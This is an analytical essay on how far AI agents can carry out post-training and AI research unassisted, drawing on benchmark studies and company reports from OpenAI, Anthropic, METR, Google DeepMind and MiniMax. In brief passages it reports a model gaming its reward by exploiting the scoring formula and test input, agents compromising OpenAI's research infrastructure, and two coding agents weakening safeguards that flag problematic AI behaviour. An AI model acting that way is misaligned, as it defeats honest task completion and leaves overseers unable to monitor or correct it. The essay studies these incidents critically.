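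On PostTrainBench Lite, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 53.29 when Gao and colleagues used both filters, compared with 30.66 with only the behaviour filter and 26.13 with only the outcome filter. Either filter alone lets through bad examples, because a careful attempt can achieve nothing and a sloppy one can succeed by luck. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Lite has only 12 combinations and function calling accounts for more than half of the gain from adding the outcome filter to the behaviour filter.

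The filters also limited what the agent learned. Attempts at hard mathematics rarely improved the target model, so the outcome filter discarded them, and the trained agent remained weak on AIME. The examples contained no distillation from a teacher, and the agent did poorly on creative writing, where the biggest gains often depend on distillation.

### Learning by trial and error

An agent that learns from examples mostly learns the strategies in them. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach it other strategies by letting it try things and rewarding whatever works. Two projects from 2025 trained agents this way on ordinary machine-learning tasks, such as training an image classifier. These tasks are simpler than post-training a language model.

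Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on nine tasks. It first imitated 10,000 recorded attempts by an agent using GPT-4o mini, then practised with PPO. Running a whole attempt for every update would have been too slow, so the model started from a saved point in a recorded attempt and took just one step. A step that caused an error earned −1, and a neutral one earned 0. A successful change to the code earned

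$$\frac{m_{t+1}-m_t}{m_{\mathrm{best}}-m_{\mathrm{init}}}$$

where $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the scores before and after the change, $m_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the starting code's score and $m_{\mathrm{best}}$ is the best human score. If the starting code has 60% accuracy and the best human solution has 90%, a change that raises accuracy from 70% to 76% earns 6/30, or 0.2.

On ten new tasks, the trained agent improved on the starting code by an average of 15.9%. This gain needed both stages of training, since imitation alone gave almost no improvement and reinforcement learning without imitation made the results 6.2% worse. Two of the ten tasks account for nearly 80% of the average gain, so it is weaker evidence that the skill transfers broadly than it first appears.

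In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) skipped imitation and trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 Kaggle competition tasks. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning favours quick solutions. In a training period of length $T$, the number of completed samples of a solution $x$ is about

$$n_x\approx\frac{\pi(x\mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

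where $\pi(x\mid s)$ is the probability that the model proposes $x$ for task $s$, and $\Delta t_x$ is the time it takes to run. A program that takes one second therefore contributes 100 times as many updates as an equally likely one that takes 100 seconds, even if the slower one is better. Multiplying each update by its running time cancels the bias.

The small model beat a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. But its reward was its score on the test data, and the reported results are the best of 128 attempts, so the comparison favours it. Training also took one to three days on eight GPUs for each task, and the researchers left generalisation to new tasks for later work. People still had to design the reward carefully. In an early version, the model solved a text task without any machine learning, by coding the scoring formula and searching the test input for the best phrase.

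Practising on post-training tasks would take far more compute. With 256 attempts per update and five hours per attempt, a single update could take 1,280 GPU-hours. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) generates miniature machine-learning tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples, which run more than 13 times as fast as ordinary ones. Agents trained this way won medals on Kaggle tasks at a rate 20% to 67% higher than agents trained by imitation. This approach may be harder to use for post-training, because a method that works on a tiny model and dataset can fail on larger ones.

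### Does know-how in the weights still count as human engineering?

Gao and colleagues' trained model had learned some of what people had written down and didn't need the extra guidance during the test. In one sense this is no different from an engineer's education, and we don't say that a qualified engineer still works with a teacher's help. All language models also learn from human code and papers in pretraining. If inherited knowledge counted as human engineering, no agent could work without it, and asking what agents can do without human engineers would have no practical use.

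On the other hand, people wrote the skills, read the failed attempts, identified the faults and chose the filters. If they have to do all this again for the next generation of training methods, their work has only moved to an earlier stage. A useful test is whether the agent can handle a new kind of job without new human preparation. The evidence so far is limited, because RSI-Dojo's tasks closely resemble PostTrainBench's and, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, don't cover longer research projects. The researchers also haven't used the trained model to train its successor.

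A fair test would keep the target models, computing time, available data and permitted teachers the same, and change one source of know-how at a time. For RSI-Dojo, that would mean testing the agent before and after training, both with and without the AutoTrainess skills. Gao and colleagues ran only the versions with skills. Their comparison isolates the effect of training fairly well, but it can't show whether the trained agent still needs the skills. All their agents also had useful datasets on disk, including some that other agents had found in published PostTrainBench runs.

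Comparisons with other companies' models need a further control, because a model does better in the scaffold it trained with. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with a small model on simulated household tasks. The model succeeded on 69.7% of tasks when it used the most supportive scaffold in both training and testing, but on 59.6% when it used that scaffold only in testing. RSI-Dojo's agent was trained and tested in Codex with the AutoTrainess skills, which may have given it an advantage over GLM-5.2. Testing every agent in several scaffolds would show the size of any advantage.

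The targets should also be new. Gao and colleagues do not describe any check for overlap between their 281 practice tasks and PostTrainBench's seven benchmarks, which were all public when they collected the tasks. Organisers could avoid such overlap by choosing the targets only after developers have submitted their models, scaffolds and skills.

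## How much human steering remains inside AI companies

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, without anyone stepping in. That was double the rate in March. People still chose what to work on and often corrected the agents' work on longer tasks. Figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also show agents doing most of their work under human direction.

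These figures cover large, long-running projects, which public tests on small models can't cover. But most are companies' own figures about themselves, and nearly all describe AI research in general rather than reinforcement-learning post-training specifically.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026. The table gives the paper's main estimates of how often coding agents succeed unassisted, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

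| Delegated task | Period in 2026 | Unassisted success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

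The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI described its method in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified tasks by length and outcome, and the success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

Leaving out unclear outcomes can make a large difference to the reported success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, and the classifier labels 35 as successes, 35 as failures and 30 as unclear. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in open-ended work, where success is hardest to define.

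OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose an agent completes 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If 26 of every 100 delegated tasks are clear, its success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what the agent is good at and start delegating 72 clear tasks in every 100, the rate rises to 46%, although the agent hasn't changed. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, because a clear task and a vague one may both take three hours.

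The doubling could also understate how much the agents improved, because researchers may give better agents harder work. OpenAI's September data show researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks over the year.

The gap between 79% and 25% is easier to explain. An agent that monitors a run reads measurements and reports problems, so its mistakes usually don't break anything, while a small error in serving code can stop every job that depends on it. The 79% also depends on how many runs had problems. If three quarters of the runs were healthy and the agent handled all of those correctly, a 79% score would mean it handled only 16% of the faulty ones correctly.

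### What people at OpenAI still do

According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't measure how much people contributed, because a one-line reminder and a complete change of approach both count as an intervention.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens by research task, using a list from Epoch AI that has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and run monitoring had grown noticeably, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share.

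Token counts exaggerate the gap between planning and coding, because a decision to stop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's description of the division of labour is more informative. It says that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the agents as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers".

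Researchers also needed less technical help from one another. Several teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. This fits staff reports that agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure.

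Agent work at OpenAI grew quickly. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day from the November report. At that ratio, a researcher who only supervised would have about 84 minutes for each eight hours of agent work, so people can't be watching most of what the agents do, even if they still make the main decisions.

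More agent time doesn't necessarily mean more research. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, but part of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, so the figures cover more than scientists.

Staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning low-quality output in bulk. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The example is from pretraining, but it suggests agents had started to contribute to research ideas as well as carry them out.

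OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. This is weak evidence of what the agents contribute, because the question was hypothetical. METR (2026) raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research showing that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

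### Anthropic's ratings and METR's investigation

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, rather than how often agents succeed. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Rundown AI points out that the measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because a task that an agent led but that needed several corrections would count towards Anthropic's figure and not OpenAI's. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude did nearly all the work, but the engineer made the decision that could affect other people's experiments.

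METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks from August to October examining Anthropic from the inside, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

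METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

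METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other causes for about 0.2. METR says this estimate is substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. There was no control group, since nobody can repeat the same year at the same company without its agents.

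Readers can't check much of the reasoning either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

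Even if the estimate is right, it reveals little about how much people steer. A standard formula for the effect of speeding up part of a job is

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

where $S$ is the overall speed-up, $f$ is the share of the original working time that agents take over, and $k$ is how many times faster they do it. If agents do 56% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes twice as fast, even though people still do the other 44% at their old speed. The formula ignores limits such as computing power, but it shows that a company could double its pace while people made every important decision.

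The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. He also notes that the acceleration is much easier to see when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. That is a good reason to take METR's access seriously. But the extrapolation assumes that agents will take over research judgement as quickly as they took over coding, and the interviews at OpenAI suggest that judgement is lagging.

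Two weeks later, METR published evidence about models anyone can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Their evaluations are independent of any company's account of its own work, but they measure what models can do on test tasks, not how often an engineer inside a company has to step in.

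### Google DeepMind's slower picture

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company found no significant speed-up in its progress. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

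The remaining 12% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% success rate because Google DeepMind counted code changes, and most research tasks involve several of them. A change can be anything from a corrected setting to a new training system. Google DeepMind also counted a person as contributing whether they wrote one line or nearly all of the change. Still, the figure shows that an agent can write most of the code while people remain involved in most of the changes.

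On 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much less cautious. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Part of the apparent contradiction may come from different uses of "recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2026) describes it as AI designing and building its successors with little human intervention. The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which is compatible with people steering 88% of code changes. Agents can also shorten the time between releases without increasing yearly progress. Still, "a major factor" is hard to reconcile with no significant speed-up seven or eight weeks earlier, and the October account is better evidence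 because it rests on measurements.

### What the figures cover in reinforcement learning

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, makes the most direct claim about reinforcement learning, saying that its M2.7 model handles a large share of its reinforcement-learning team's workflow. During M2.7's development, MiniMax had the model update its own memory and write dozens of skills, which are written instructions, to help with reinforcement-learning experiments. The model then revised these skills and its scaffold based on the results.

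According to The Decoder, a technology news site, MiniMax's agent reads the research literature, tracks experiments, debugs, analyses measurements and fixes code as part of the team's daily work. Most of this is monitoring and debugging, the work OpenAI's agents did best. The reported tasks don't include deciding what the target model should learn or what counts as a good answer.

A share of a workflow is also different from a success rate. It could refer to steps, hours saved or text produced, and each measure would give a different result. An agent that checks a dashboard every ten minutes performs many steps without doing much of the difficult work. MiniMax also made the claim while announcing a product it wanted people to use.

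In its clearest example of M2.7 working alone, MiniMax had an internal version of the model optimise a programming scaffold for more than 100 rounds, studying failed attempts and modifying the software. This is useful engineering, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. i-SCOOP's *MiniMax M2.7 improves itself* also describes the result as revision of the surrounding system, not autonomous retraining.

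Two of OpenAI's figures are closely related to reinforcement learning, but both also cover other work. The monitoring figure includes other kinds of training runs, and the inference figure is for code that both generates rollouts and serves finished models to customers. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time on inference code would need a lot of help to build a new rollout system inside OpenAI, though it might operate an existing one well.

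OpenAI published separate data on the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which show that people made some very large decisions. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the software that ran training environments on 20 July 2026. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

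Agents could carry out much of the training, but people decided which training could go ahead. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led to tighter restrictions on that model. Computing power assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Other models took on a larger share of the work, which offset about 85% of the decline.

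METR's staff also saw measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning at Anthropic, and of the computing power used in each, according to METR's description of its access, which Mowshowitz quotes. METR's published estimate combines all sources of progress, so it can't show how much faster reinforcement learning has become or how much of it agents do alone.

### Do the figures show autonomy?

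The best argument that agents have become nearly autonomous on bounded tasks is that several kinds of evidence agree. OpenAI's success rates rose in both length bands, and its agents monitored runs without help 79% of the time. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, which is stronger evidence than a survey answer because they had experiments to finish. METR reached its conclusion about acceleration after examining another company's private data. In public tests on small models, agents completed whole training jobs without intervention, so the evidence for unassisted work doesn't come only from companies' reports about themselves.

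The counterargument is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they are more likely to choose ones they expect an agent to finish. The completion rate excludes the rest. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents completed 46% of those, agents would have completed only 23% of all such tasks. OpenAI also sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that they succeed. Both its September classifier and part of Anthropic's index use AI to judge AI, and the judge may miss the same faults as the agent it assesses.

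A company may have reasons to understate its automation, rather than exaggerate it, when safety rules apply above a certain level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded in its August report.

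Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show near-autonomy across research. Success rates of 46% and 35% mean that most of the delegated tasks in those bands either failed or needed help. The chance of failure also grows with each task in a project. If a project needed five consecutive tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of unassisted success and no second attempt, an agent would complete all five only 2% of the time. At 79% per task, it would complete all five 31% of the time. In practice, agents can retry, but an unnoticed mistake can spoil every later step.

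Agents can fairly be described as nearly autonomous in monitoring, and perhaps in some routine troubleshooting, but not in work on serving code. There is little sign that they are close to autonomous in setting research goals. Owen and Bye found a similar limit when they asked agents to invent a training method. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's own view is that "humans are still central to AI development".

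Even an agent that can finish a task alone may need close supervision. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Unassisted success rates don't include the time people spend checking the work afterwards.

OpenAI could measure how much of the improvement is real by giving its October agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March. The graders shouldn't know which agent did the work. Researchers would also need to record the tasks they kept for themselves and give some of those to agents.
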